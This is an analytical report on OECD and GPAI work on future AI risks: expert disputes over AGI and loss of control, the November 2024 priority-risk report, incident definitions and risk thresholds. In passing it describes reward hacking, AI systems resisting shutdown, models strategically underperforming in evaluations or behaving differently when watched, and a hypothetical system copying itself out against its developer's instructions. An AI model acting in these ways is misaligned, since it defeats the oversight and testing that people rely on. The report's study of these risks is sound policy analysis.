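For the September meeting, Hobbs took the 20% of items that members had rated most important and kept those in the upper half of the actionability scale. He used these to write lists of desirable and undesirable futures. The undesirable ones included international competition that "drives a race to the bottom on AI safety and ethics". Loss of control did not appear by name in either list.

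The method may have made that more likely, because a risk that experts considered grave but almost impossible for governments to reduce would have scored low on actionability and dropped out. Several members worried that people would misread the results, and asked the OECD to explain that a low score meant a difficult problem, not an unimportant one. Others suspected a bias in favour of AI safety, because respondents tended to give high scores to ideas they already understood.

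Members also disagreed about how much priority to give AI safety. One, who considered it a narrower subject, wanted the group to put AI's broad effects on society first, partly because countries in the Global South had different needs. Another agreed that governance was the final aim but thought safety work would help governments regulate. Members then used the scenarios at a public exercise in November 2023, and the survey became a source for the ten priority risks in the OECD's November 2024 report.

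### The dispute of June 2024

By its fifth meeting, on 25 June 2024, the group had more than 65 members and needed a plan for its second year. It met just after two days of AIGO meetings, and the organisers invited government delegates to stay. Officials who might later have to approve the group's work could therefore hear its members argue about AGI, which came up throughout the session.

Several members wanted the group to study artificial general intelligence (AGI) in depth. They asked what would happen if AGI arrived by 2027, as some experts and company leaders predicted, and how governments could prepare. Some proposed a separate workstream to develop scenarios, examine how to align AGI with human preferences and look for ways to reduce the risk of people losing control of it.

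Members also saw a reason to cover the subject even if they doubted such forecasts. Some AI companies had made AGI their stated mission, and the press was covering it heavily. Policymakers would have to respond to claims about AGI whether or not they were true, so an explanation of the debate might help them.

The sceptics had several objections. Some thought the AI world already paid too much attention to AGI, in both its utopian and its doomsday versions. One member was willing to discuss AGI but did not want it to dominate. This member thought that people might have overestimated generative AI when it first appeared, and that narrower systems could cause tremendous problems without becoming AGI. The member also suspected that large technology companies often promoted talk of AGI to attract funding. Another participant wanted to look first at the evidence for each risk on the group's list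 and give priority to the best-supported ones.

Investors may pay more for a firm that seems close to a historic breakthrough, which is a good reason to discount companies' own forecasts. It is a weaker reason to doubt the argument about control. Russell made that argument as a university professor, and he had told the OECD that larger language models alone would not lead to AGI, a claim unlikely to help the companies building them raise money.

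The objection about evidence is harder to answer. An organisation that advises governments has to choose among dozens of possible risks, and the strength of the evidence is a sensible criterion. But evidence about systems that do not yet exist can only be indirect, so applying this criterion strictly would nearly always favour harms that have already happened, and the OECD had created the group to look beyond those. The members who wanted more work on AGI thought that governments needed to prepare before the evidence was conclusive. Their opponents were not convinced that the possibility deserved so much of a small programme's time. Better evidence about reward hacking or about systems resisting correction might have reduced their disagreement, but they would still have had to decide how to weigh an unlikely disaster against a common harm.

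Some members suggested ways around the dispute. One proposed studying "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improved dramatically while familiar faults remained. Others were interested in agentic AI, systems that carry out a range of tasks with growing autonomy. Such systems might eventually lead to AGI, but even members who doubted that AGI would arrive could accept that agentic systems could cause trouble.

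One member wanted more attention to national security. The Secretariat replied that the OECD's remit does not include defence, which limited what it could recommend. The OECD is therefore poorly placed to deal with military competition, one of the main reasons countries might race to develop AI.

The co-chairs and the Secretariat had expected the dispute. Before the discussion began, Rossi presented their proposals to explain the different sides of the debate over loss of control and to reserve formal publications for subjects that had members' full support. Explaining the disagreement would not have required anyone to concede, and it would have suited the group's earlier decision not to force a consensus. The proposal on formal publications was less favourable to the subject, because publication would depend on the support of governments rather than the experts.

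In its summary of the meeting, the OECD referred to "some" and "several" members without giving numbers, so the balance of opinion that day is unknown.

### From control to capabilities

The group met next on 14 November 2024, after the OECD and GPAI had formed a partnership. Bengio presented a draft of the international report on the safety of advanced AI, and other speakers gave early results from a survey on risk thresholds. The OECD did not mention AGI or loss of control in its summary of the meeting.

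Daniel Faggella, the founder of the research firm Emerj, attended the meeting, and an article by his colleague DeMello gave a different impression of it. *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* reported a "rare candid discussion" of AGI in which some people expressed concern about losing control of advanced systems, but most were hesitant to make it a near-term priority. This is a second-hand report on a business website, so it is weak evidence for a majority view, though it fits the June dispute and the work that the group chose next.

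GPAI's proposals for 2025 included projects on agentic AI, on "red lines" in high-risk industries and on building safety into AI systems from the start. The members thought they could contribute most by developing scenarios, one set about how AI's abilities might evolve and another about its effects on particular parts of society. They also asked for a clear process for handling disagreements and room to reflect them in publications. One expert suggested publishing the range of members' opinions instead of seeking consensus.

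No published study of the disagreement over loss of control has been found, and the OECD did not mention one in its summaries of the two meetings after the proposal, though a blog post or working paper could be easy to miss. At least in public, the group moved on to questions about what AI systems would be able to do.

At the seventh meeting, on 17 March 2025, Schönstein proposed four scenarios, ranging from a plateau in AI's capabilities to "transformative" advances. The group would collect evidence for and against each one and assess how likely it was. Several experts objected that the scenarios followed a single line from weaker to stronger AI. They pointed out that two futures with equally capable systems could look very different, depending on how well the systems' values matched people's, how reliable the systems were and how much they acted on their own.

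That objection raised the central issue in the earlier dispute, since a highly capable system is much more dangerous if its operators cannot direct it. Others replied that scenarios with too many variables would be hard to compare or to support with evidence. The proposed compromise was to begin with technical capabilities and consider further variables later. This was a reasonable way to organise the research, but it postponed the question that had divided the group.

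Control came up more directly in the discussion of agentic AI. An Anthropic representative showed how the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model could help congressional staff analyse bills and draft emails. Participants wanted people to review such systems' work at critical points, because an early mistake could grow over a series of steps. According to the OECD (2025), they also worried about AI "disregarding human instructions", which they discussed together with whether users or developers should be liable. Lawyers and regulators could recognise this problem much more easily than that of controlling a superhuman intelligence.

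Some experts thought 2035, the target year for the scenarios, was too far away for such a fast-changing field, and the group agreed to consider earlier dates such as 2027 and 2030. The OECD's working paper on AI trajectories, published in 2026, covers the period to 2030 and acknowledges comments from the group's members. As of January 2026, the latest summary on the OECD's public list of the group's meetings was for March 2025.

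## The November 2024 report on future AI risks

While the Expert Group on AI Futures argued about AGI in June 2024, the Secretariat was already turning the group's survey into a report. The OECD published it on 14 November 2024 as *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*. Its ten priority risks include race dynamics and misaligned objectives. The other eight are cyberattacks, disinformation, concentrated power, failures in critical systems, surveillance, governments that cannot keep up, opaque systems and inequality.

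The report has more official standing than the workshop and conference summaries that had raised the same two risks. Those summaries needed no government's approval. The OECD labels the report a policy paper, and the catalogues list it under the OECD's name rather than those of individual staff. The Secretariat's June draft covered 21 benefits, 38 risks (five fewer than the survey) and 66 policy options. According to the OECD, the Secretariat planned to revise this draft and then have AIGO review it before publication.

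Government delegates should therefore have had a chance to object to the passages on races and misalignment, and both risks stayed on the list. That suggests no delegation objected strongly to including them, but not that governments agreed with the passages.

The report got some attention inside the OECD. On the day it came out, one of the Expert Group's co-chairs told members about it and about the use of its scenarios in the OECD's Global Strategy Group, a forum for senior officials from national capitals (OECD, 2025).

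### Race dynamics

According to the OECD's blog post on the report, *AI's potential futures*, companies and countries are racing to develop AI, and the pressure may lead them to put speed before safety. They may then test too little and release harmful systems. If oversight is weak, unsafe applications could spread and cause "societal and economic harm".

The OECD post presents the race as a fact and hedges everything after it. It gives no example of a developer that cut its testing short because of a rival, and it cites no study. This evidence matters because few people would dispute that AI companies compete, but the claim that competition leads them to cut testing is doubtful. A company might also release a badly tested system because its managers did not know about a danger, or knew and thought it was exaggerated. Easing the competition would do little about either mistake. Better evidence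 would be, for example, a company that had planned two months of tests and dropped half of them after a competitor announced a launch date.

The link is plausible in theory, but it conflicts with a hope that governments expressed in 2019. In the preamble to the AI Principles, the Council wanted companies to compete on trustworthiness. If customers prefer safer products, competition should lead to more testing, whereas the race argument assumes that it leads to less.

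Both could be right about different harms. A customer who gets bad answers from a chatbot can switch to another one, so competition gives developers a reason to fix that fault. The same customer can't easily tell whether the model would help someone attack a power grid, and most victims of such an attack would not be customers. Competition may therefore improve everyday reliability without improving protection against rare and severe harm, because that protection takes time and money and wins few sales. If so, the race argument is strongest for catastrophic risks, although the post links it only to social and economic harm.

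PPC Land's *OECD Expert Group maps future AI landscape*, a trade-press article on the report, says that a race to the bottom on safety standards could have catastrophic consequences as AI systems grow more sophisticated and autonomous. This is a journalist's paraphrase, and the OECD's own post puts catastrophe under misalignment, so the article is weak evidence that the OECD expected a race to end in catastrophe.

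The race is even less visible in DataGuidance's *OECD publishes report on future AI risks, benefits, and policy*, a summary for compliance lawyers. It describes the corresponding risk as developing and deploying AI with "insufficient consideration of AI safety and trustworthiness", which could apply to a careless monopolist as well as to two rivals. The distinction matters to regulators because one country's inspectors can deal with a monopolist's carelessness, but a race between countries requires an agreement between them.

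### From biased hiring to catastrophe

The post begins its account of misaligned objectives with the difficulty of specifying goals for an AI system that fully match what people intend and value. Its example is a system that reviews CVs and learns from past hiring data to repeat old patterns of discrimination.

Suppose a company wants to find the applicants who would do a job best. It cannot measure that directly, so its developers train a system on records of whom managers hired before. If those managers favoured men, the system will probably learn to favour men too. It will predict the managers' choices well, as it was trained to do, but it will not find the applicants the company wanted.

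The hiring example is a real case of misalignment and a very familiar one. Governments had listed bias as a risk in principle 1.4 in 2019. An official who had never heard of alignment research would recognise the problem at once and know which ministry dealt with it.

The post's next sentence, its last on the subject, is the only one that contains the word "catastrophic". According to that sentence, misalignment could lead to harmful decisions or actions, "including possible catastrophic consequences", particularly as AI becomes more autonomous and more embedded in society. The claim has two hedges, "could" and "possible". The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the post.

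An employer using the biased CV screener can compare the rejection rates of men and women, find the pattern and switch the system off. The screener does nothing to prevent this. For a similar fault to cause mass casualties, a system would need far more power to act, and people would have to miss the problem or be unable to stop it. The post does not describe how either condition would arise.

The two conditions the post does mention lead to different disasters. Greater autonomy would let a system take many steps that nobody checked, and a capable enough system might work around attempts to correct it. Embedding a system in the economy is dangerous because people come to depend on it. If most hospitals in a country relied on one flawed model and had let go the staff who once did its work, switching it off could be dangerous even if the model did nothing to prevent it. This second case resembles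 gradual loss of control. The post's final clause covers both cases, so a reader can accept it without believing that an AI system would ever resist its operators.

Linking the new worry to the old one helps the argument because sceptics in the Expert Group had complained that talk of AGI drew attention away from present harms, and the hiring example is a present harm. The example also shows that the basic fault, a gap between what developers reward and what people want, already occurs in ordinary software.

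The drawback is that governments may assume the familiar remedy is enough. An auditor can test for sex discrimination because they know what to look for. Testing for an objective that nobody anticipated is much harder, especially if the system behaves differently when people are watching it. A ministry that ordered bias audits could reasonably believe it had dealt with misalignment as the post explains it, while having done very little about the last clause of that explanation.

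The DataGuidance summary describes the risk as "unexpected harms" from misalignment with the preferences of "human stakeholders". This is broader than a mismatch with what developers or users intend. If an employer wanted to discriminate, a hiring system could do exactly what the employer intended and still ignore the preferences of rejected applicants, who are also stakeholders. The broader wording makes misalignment partly a question of whose interests count, which again is easier for governments to recognise than a machine with unwanted goals.

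The post, which summarizes a report about potential future risks, also describes all ten risks as "present today". This is true of the hiring example but cannot be true of the catastrophe.

### Loss of control in the Digital Economy Outlook

*The future of artificial intelligence*, a chapter of the OECD's Digital Economy Outlook from earlier in 2024, covers the steps that the blog post skips. It has a passage on "maintaining human control of AI systems" and on alignment.

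It begins with faults in existing kinds of software. If a social media company rewards a system for keeping users engaged, the system could promote articles with extreme views because these hold people's attention. Users might be better off with balanced material, and might even prefer it on reflection. This is reward hacking. It resembles the feared disaster more closely than the hiring example does, because the social media system finds a way to score well that its developers did not foresee, whereas the CV screener copies a human fault.

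The chapter then presents the argument about unintended subgoals, which some experts extend to a system resisting being switched off. Others add that if machines learned to improve themselves, their abilities might grow faster than people could respond, and faults that are tolerable in simple systems could become extreme.

The OECD then gives the opposing case. It describes AGI, which it treats as necessary for these scenarios, as hypothetical and highly controversial. Citing the AI researcher Yann LeCun, it reports an objection that AGI may be so hard to build that worrying about misalignment is premature without agreed definitions. It also warns that the research has few peer-reviewed articles, poor modelling techniques and no standard terminology.

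LeCun's objection works better against the end of the argument than against its beginning. If AGI is decades away, nobody needs to worry yet about a superhuman system defending itself, but hiring software that discriminates is already a problem. The chapter probably also ties loss of control too closely to AGI, since people can lose control of fairly simple systems. Trading software is nowhere near human intelligence, yet it can lose a bank a great deal of money before anyone reacts. More general systems would also be able to cause harm in many different settings and anticipate attempts to correct them.

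The evidence in the passage is uneven. The OECD cited technical research on reward hacking, but for resistance to shutdown it relied on a 2019 work by Stuart Russell, who also co-chaired its Expert Group, and for runaway self-improvement on a theoretical paper from 2014. Its claim that nobody has robust alignment methods rests on a 2022 OECD document, an academic list of unsolved problems, and the Expert Group's survey. According to the OECD (2023), the outside experts at its October 2022 workshop had said much the same. Their agreement is useful, but the OECD was to some extent consulting the same circle of people more than once.

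In the survey the chapter describes, some members rated loss of control among the most important risks and others rated it among the least important. Members also ranked the lack of robust methods for aligning AI with human values among the most important risks. They therefore largely agreed that alignment was an unsolved engineering problem, but disagreed sharply about how severe the consequences could be.

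This split probably helps to explain the November list. Sceptics and believers could both call misaligned objectives a priority because the term describes an unsolved problem, while loss of control is only one possible result. An item that half the group scores very high and half very low will also have a middling average. The Secretariat's method of combining importance with actionability may have affected the list too, and the published scores are not enough to separate the two explanations.

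Below is the wording of the chapter beside the two short official accounts of the November report.

| Subject | Digital Economy Outlook chapter | Abstract of the November report | Blog post on the November report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | In the key findings and a separate passage, attributed to "some experts" and followed by objections | Absent | Absent |
| "Catastrophic" | In quotation marks, from the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, about the most capable models | Absent | Once, as a "possible" consequence of misalignment |
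| Misalignment | Explained step by step, with doubts about AGI | Absent | One of ten risks, illustrated by CV screening |
| Races between developers | Not among the risks it discusses separately | Absent | One of ten risks, treated as already under way |

The Outlook uses the alarming phrase, but its key findings have one sentence on how humans could lose control of AGI and two on why people dispute the idea or think it a distraction. The blog post drops both the phrase and the objections, and makes a milder claim in the OECD's own voice. The November wording is bolder in one respect and more cautious in another, so the two texts do not show steady progress towards accepting the risk.

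The post attributes one extreme outcome to "some experts", namely that whoever controls the main AI systems might use them for surveillance, subjugation or authoritarian rule. It gives no such attribution for the catastrophic consequences of misalignment. The staff may have thought the political claim was more likely to offend.

The post mentions AGI only once, under economic growth, and does not present it as a possible danger. It says AGI might bring a "speculative ten-fold increase" in world GDP, a figure Russell had used in his 2023 speech alongside a warning about control.

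### What the abstract leaves out

The abstract of the November report gives five examples of the ten priority risks: cyberattacks; manipulation, disinformation and fraud; concentration of power; incidents in critical systems; and inequality and poverty. Race dynamics and misalignment are not among them.

The abstract's examples are risks one, two, five, six and ten in the blog post's numbering. The jump from two to five leaves out exactly the two risks that come from AI safety research. This is weak evidence that someone found those two embarrassing.

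But the abstract also omits surveillance, slow-moving governments and opaque systems. Privacy and transparency have been in the AI Principles since 2019, so the OECD would have had no need to hide concerns about them. An abstract has room for only a few examples, and a writer would naturally choose risks that new readers can understand from a single phrase, such as "cyberattacks", over those that need a paragraph of explanation, such as "misaligned objectives".

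The policy half of the abstract also makes it unlikely that the two risks were left out to hide the subject. Its four examples include AI "red lines" and investment in AI safety, and "AI safety" is one of the report's catalogue keywords. The omission cannot show that a government objected, or that the OECD thought the two risks less serious than the five it mentioned.

Library catalogues and the OECD's own AI website reproduce the report's abstract. The full report is 71 pages long, according to a library record. A busy official who read only the abstract could easily get the impression that the OECD's main worries about future AI were hackers, fraud and inequality.

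### What the OECD asked governments to do

Three of the report's ten policy priorities bear most directly on races and misalignment. The blog post describes them as governments working together on global AI safety standards, funding safety research, and banning "red line" uses.

The standards are meant to stop unsafe practices that competition encourages. In principle this suits the problem, because a developer that wants to test for longer loses less by doing so if its rivals must do the same. The post does not specify who would write the standards, who would check compliance or what would happen to a country that ignored them. A race between countries is particularly awkward for the OECD because China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI. In the Outlook chapter, the OECD counted China among the leaders in AI research, with more publications since 2019 than the United States or the European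 Union.

OECD members are also taking part in the race. The same chapter describes governments redoubling their research efforts to catch up with the leaders. It also uses "race" approvingly, in a section on where countries stand "in the race to implement trustworthy AI".

Another of the ten priorities is to prevent excessive concentration of power, which governments should do by ensuring fair competition and making technology available to all. This makes agreement on safety harder because it increases the number of competing developers. Fair competition and agreement on safety are compatible if every company has to meet the same minimum standard and is free to compete on everything else. However, small firms would have to be able to afford to meet the standard, or it would protect large firms from competition, and testing for severe risks is unlikely to be cheap.

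The request for safety research is the one most clearly aimed at misalignment. It covers alignment with human values, understanding how systems reach their outputs, and evaluating capabilities that could lead to incidents or dangerous uses. The post doesn't suggest an amount, so a government could claim to have followed the advice by funding one university project. The OECD had not provided a starting point either. The Outlook chapter lists what governments spend on AI research, such as the European Union's EUR 1 billion a year, but not how much of it goes to safety.

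Red lines sound like the strongest request, but how strong they are depends on the account. According to the blog post, governments should "explicitly" ban applications that could severely infringe human rights or are prone to misuse. According to DataGuidance, governments should "consider approaches to restrict or prevent" certain systems, which they could do without restricting any.

Banning uses of AI is also different from banning systems. A ban on uses works when a person chooses the forbidden use, as a police force might with mass facial recognition. With a misaligned system, nobody has chosen the harm. A company could legally use software to manage a warehouse, for example, and the software could still do the job in a dangerous way. A red line would address this only if it applied to what a system can do or tends to do, which is closer to a risk threshold. DataGuidance's phrase could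 cover red lines of that kind, though the post's examples do not.

The Expert Group had supported a more direct measure, the "controlled training and deployment" of high-risk AI models. According to the Outlook chapter, this was among the solutions that members agreed were most important, along with liability rules, red lines, research on evaluating systems and a duty for AI to disclose that it is AI. Controlled training would let governments intervene before a dangerous system existed. It is not one of the ten priorities in the post. The nearest equivalent there is risk management by the organisations that deploy AI, including an assessment of harms before use. Controlled training may well be among the 66 policy options, but it lost its prominence. Moratoriums and bans on advanced AI and international statements on the risks of AGI had attracted less agreement from the start.

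The OECD also reviewed existing policies for gaps. The post puts most stress on the gap in governments' ability to look ahead, and calls for more investment in foresight. It adds that policymakers have thought too little about a future in which AI displaces so much labour that wages and employment change fundamentally. PPC Land reports that the experts welcomed the EU's AI Act, the G7's work and national strategies, but considered them insufficient for the scale of the problem.

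Foresight would help with races, because countries find it easier to agree on limits before one of them has a large lead to protect. It would help less with misalignment, because nobody has found an alignment method that governments could adopt the way they can copy another country's liability law within a year or two. The Outlook repeated the 2022 workshop's warning that traditional safeguards cannot make deep learning systems reliable.

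## Defining severe harm

A government that wants to keep dangerous AI off the market has to decide how much danger to accept. To help answer this, OECD staff and outside experts defined grades of harm for events that had happened or nearly happened, and government delegates approved the definitions in March 2024. They also asked where to set thresholds that would require a developer to add safeguards or stop before anyone got hurt. Thresholds matter more for loss of control, because a report filed afterwards may come too late, but the OECD's work on them seems to have consisted only of a consultation, a survey and a conference session.

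### Grades of harm

Experts discussed early versions of the definitions in informal workshops between July and October 2022. In November, the Secretariat gave AIGO a concept note on a common way to report AI incidents. The OECD also compared more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. From 2023, a new expert group on AI incidents discussed the drafts. Its co-chairs came from the European Commission, the White House, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Jožef Stefan Institute. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sorted events by whether harm had occurred and how severe it was.

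| Term | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | It could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster |
| AI incident | It leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to someone's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting basic rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
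| Serious AI incident | It leads to a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
| AI disaster | A serious AI incident disrupts the functioning of a community or society, and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources |

The Digital Policy Committee approved *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, so the paper has more official backing than the "working paper" label on its OECD web page suggests. Perset and Aranda still called the definitions preliminary, and no government has to use them.

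A single death makes an incident serious, and this is the only clear threshold. Other harms have to be judged "serious", a word each country may interpret differently, and Perset and Aranda left how to judge it for later discussion. According to the OECD's blog post *Name it to tame it*, the definitions are meant to give regulators in different countries a common point of reference. They will work less well for counting serious incidents, because two countries could grade the same event differently.

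Read literally, the infrastructure test covers only irreversible disruption. It would not cover an AI fault that blacked out a country for a week if engineers then restored the power. The blackout would probably still count as serious, because some people would die in it. The test's wording matches the EU's AI Act, with which Perset and Aranda deliberately aligned their definition.

The definition of a disaster comes from the United Nations and the Red Cross, which look at whether people can cope rather than at how many die. This suits relief agencies, which need to know where to send help, but it fits catastrophic harm less well. Flooding one village because software opened the wrong dam gates could count as an AI disaster, while a faulty medical system that killed 2,000 patients in twenty countries over several years might count only as a serious incident, because no community stopped functioning.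 Disaster is also the highest category, so it would cover both the flooded village and the death of most of humanity.

The hazard definitions depend on the word "plausibly", but Perset and Aranda gave no probability for it. Near misses count as hazards, and so do AI-related risks more generally if they could lead to an incident. A pessimist could therefore call the training of every leading new model a serious hazard, while a sceptic could ask for a particular event that had almost gone wrong.

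### The reporting framework

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) used the definitions to outline a reporting form. They collected 88 possible questions from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its product recalls portal, its AI Incidents Monitor and a database run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. They kept ten questions that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 to fill gaps.

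Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the event, information about the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. For severity, the person reporting chooses one of the five grades or writes in another answer. The number of deaths and the size of any financial loss are optional.

GPAI approved the framework by written procedure on 13 December 2024, so its members outside the OECD could have blocked it. Indian officials were among the contributors. The framework does not itself require anyone to report. Governments can base a compulsory or voluntary reporting scheme on it, and can make more of the questions mandatory.

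The OECD planned to test the definition in the AI Incidents Monitor, which then gathered cases from news stories. The monitor's severity scale dealt mostly with physical harm and ran from hazard through injury to death. Because the monitor relied on the news, it would also miss a near miss inside a laboratory unless a journalist heard about it. Perset and colleagues wanted to let people submit reports directly, which could help if employees of AI companies were willing to submit them.

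Despite the OECD's approved definitions, there was still no consensus outside the organisation in July 2025 on what an AI "incident" was, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### Classifying a deepfake scam

The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, a blog post on the framework, opens with a real case in which fraudsters posed as the actor Brad Pitt to deceive a woman, at considerable cost to her.

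The scam was an AI incident rather than just a hazard because it did actual harm. Perset and Aranda counted financial loss as harm to property and psychological harm as harm to health. They also counted deliberate misuse as a form of use, so the scam qualifies even though the AI probably worked exactly as the fraudsters wanted.

It is harder to decide whether the scam was a serious incident. The case involved no death, so the answer depends on whether the woman's loss was "serious harm to property" or her distress was serious harm to health. An official who thinks about individual victims could easily say yes because she lost her savings, while one who monitors national risks might reserve "serious" for larger events. Both would be following the OECD's definition. The scam was clearly not a disaster, because one person's loss does not stop a community from functioning.

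On the form, the AI system's role would fall under "overreliance and intentional misuse", and the harm would be economic and possibly psychological.

The form is less well suited to loss of control. Suppose an AI system copies itself to an outside computer against its developer's instructions, and engineers delete the copy the same afternoon. Because nobody was harmed, the event is at most a serious hazard, and only if the copy could plausibly have killed someone or caused comparable damage. The engineer who reports it must then choose how the AI system was related to the event. The options include direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and human error, but none is for a system that disregarded its instructions. The engineer could choose "direct cause" and explain the rest in the description, or choose "other".

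An optional question covers how autonomous the system was, and its highest answer is "human-out-of-the-loop". Many systems work without supervision because their owners want them to, so this answer would not distinguish a system that had escaped human control from an ordinary automated one. A researcher who wanted to know how often people lost control of AI systems would have to read the descriptions one by one.

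This follows from the decision to classify events by their results, an approach that suits most regulators. A hospital inspector, for example, wants to know how badly a patient was hurt before asking why. But when a loss of control does no harm, its cause may be the most important thing about it, because the same cause might do harm in a more capable system.

### Thresholds set in advance

Incident reports help regulators learn from mistakes that society can tolerate more than once. The argument for thresholds is that regulators want to act before the first case of harm on the scale of mass casualties.

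Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, defined a threshold as a point set in advance, above which extra safeguards are necessary. Proposed thresholds are based on the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, or the estimated risk. The OECD's consultation called all of these "risk thresholds", while Schuett and colleagues used that term only for thresholds based on estimated risk.

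A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, so a regulator could act before the model exists. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it is trained on, then by six. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Increasing the model to 120 billion parameters and training it on the same data would put it above the threshold.

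A regulator could sensibly use the threshold to choose which models to examine, but not to decide which ones to forbid, because 20 billion more parameters would not turn a safe model into a dangerous one. The threshold also goes out of date quickly. If developers find a way to get the same abilities from a tenth of the computing power, a dangerous model could fall below it.

Capability thresholds are more directly tied to the danger. A developer might decide, for example, that once a model can break into a power company's network without help, the developer must guard the model against theft and offer it only to vetted customers. Evaluators would test for this ability on practice networks. The definition that Schuett and colleagues used covers both the ability and the safeguards, though others use the term for the ability alone.

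This approach relies on tests of what a model can do. Evaluators may miss an ability because they did not know how to bring it out. Schuett and colleagues also cited research on language models that strategically underperform in tests. This is a serious weakness in a threshold meant to guard against loss of control, since the models most likely to hide an ability are the ones it is supposed to identify.

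A red line, in their terminology, is an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Their main example is a list from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in March 2024, where Western and Chinese scientists agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, act to gain undue power, give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers about whether it could do these things.

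Self-copying, power-seeking and deception are all ways people might lose control of AI, so the list deals with loss of control far more directly than anything in the AI Principles. It also differs from the red lines in the OECD's November 2024 report, whose examples were forbidden uses of AI rather than forbidden abilities.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A threshold based on estimated risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In the simplest version, a regulator multiplies the two. The figures in the following example are invented.

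In a hypothetical example, a government bars companies from releasing a model if any one kind of misuse would cause more than ten expected deaths a year. A company wants to release a model with considerable knowledge of biology. The worst misuse the company can think of is a group using the model to make and release a pathogen, which the company estimates would kill 100,000 people.

For this to happen in a given year, a capable group has to try, the model has to provide help that the group could not do without, and the attack has to succeed. The company puts the chances at 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100, with each later figure assuming that the earlier steps have happened. It multiplies them:

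0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 a year

0.00001 × 100,000 deaths = 1 expected death a year

The model is well below the limit of ten, and the company may release it.

An outside reviewer uses the same method but thinks each step is five times as likely:

0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00125, or 1 in 800 a year

0.00125 × 100,000 deaths = 125 expected deaths a year

By the reviewer's estimates, the model is more than twelve times over the limit. The company and the reviewer differ by a factor of five at each step, which is a small gap for guesses about how unknown terrorists would behave, but the differences multiply to a factor of 125. If the reviewer had accepted the company's probabilities and only raised the death toll of an attack fivefold, there would have been five expected deaths, and the company could still have released the model.

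The number of deaths is also uncertain, but epidemiologists can compare it with past outbreaks, and it can't exceed the world's population. Estimates of the probability have no similar constraints, and experience corrects them very slowly. The chance of ten years passing without an attack is about 99.99 percent if the company is right and about 98.8 percent if the reviewer is right. Ten years without an attack would therefore give the government almost no evidence about which of them to believe.

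Aviation regulators use much smaller probabilities than these. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Engineers can test aircraft parts until they break, and daily flights provide more data. Developers of advanced AI have little data on past accidents, keep changing their systems, and sell them for so many purposes that nobody can list all the ways they might cause harm.

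Multiplying probability by severity also hides a choice about values. One expected death a year could mean one accidental death every year or a catastrophe that kills 100,000 people once in 100,000 years. A government might reasonably want a stricter limit for the second case, because a society can recover from scattered accidents more easily than from a catastrophe. The government could set a separate limit on the probability of very large harms, but it would still need to estimate that probability.

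One way around the problem is to use the risk estimate only to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then test models for those capabilities. The company and the reviewer would still have to argue about the probabilities, but only once, in public if the government insisted, rather than before every release. The drawback is that any mistake in the original estimate would carry over to the capability threshold.

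### From Seoul to the OECD's consultation

Interest in thresholds grew after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 27 countries and 16 AI companies committed there to define thresholds, ways to test systems against them, and measures to reduce the risk. These commitments went beyond anything governments had accepted in the OECD's own standard that month.

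Nobody can enforce the companies' commitments, and the governments and companies did not agree on what the thresholds should be. A company that sets its own threshold can put it where its next model will pass, or move it later. By the Paris summit in February 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had published safety frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk. The frameworks let outsiders compare the companies' choices, but they do not replace a government decision on how much risk the public should bear.

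The OECD opened its public consultation on 26 July 2024 and extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October. The Secretariat announced the consultation on behalf of the three co-chairs of the Expert Group on AI Futures. The co-chairs justified it partly by the group's support for the controlled development and deployment of high-risk systems, an idea the November report later left out of its ten priorities.

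The OECD described the consultation as a joint effort with "collaborating organisations", which it identified by their logos rather than in the text. The later survey paper shows that people from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative did at least some of the work, along with Choi, Sugimoto and Perset of the OECD. All three outside institutions specialise in AI or study its governance, and researchers in this field had already written several of the main papers on thresholds.

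The OECD asked the public six open questions: what they had read on the subject, whether compute thresholds were appropriate, which other thresholds might be useful, how to set thresholds and measure systems against them, what to require of systems that exceeded them, and what else to consider. Participants had to log in to comment, and 45 people replied.

Twenty-six participants, most of those who discussed compute thresholds, thought they should only supplement other thresholds. Three thought they were sufficient, and four strongly opposed them. Nineteen participants suggested capability thresholds and 13 suggested thresholds based on estimated risk, although one objected that nobody knows or can agree how to calculate the probability. Eleven brought up the autonomy of AI systems. Some of them wanted to identify dangerous abilities such as self-replication, which three participants proposed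 as a red line.

Participants therefore raised loss of control without the OECD having asked about it. But several of them, including Yoshua Bengio, work on extreme AI risks, so the replies are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. Critics such as Sara Hooker, who had written a paper on the limitations of compute thresholds, also took part.

### The expert survey

Schuett and colleagues ran a larger survey from mid-September to mid-October 2024. They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 (43.8 percent) took part, though only about 115 answered the last questions.

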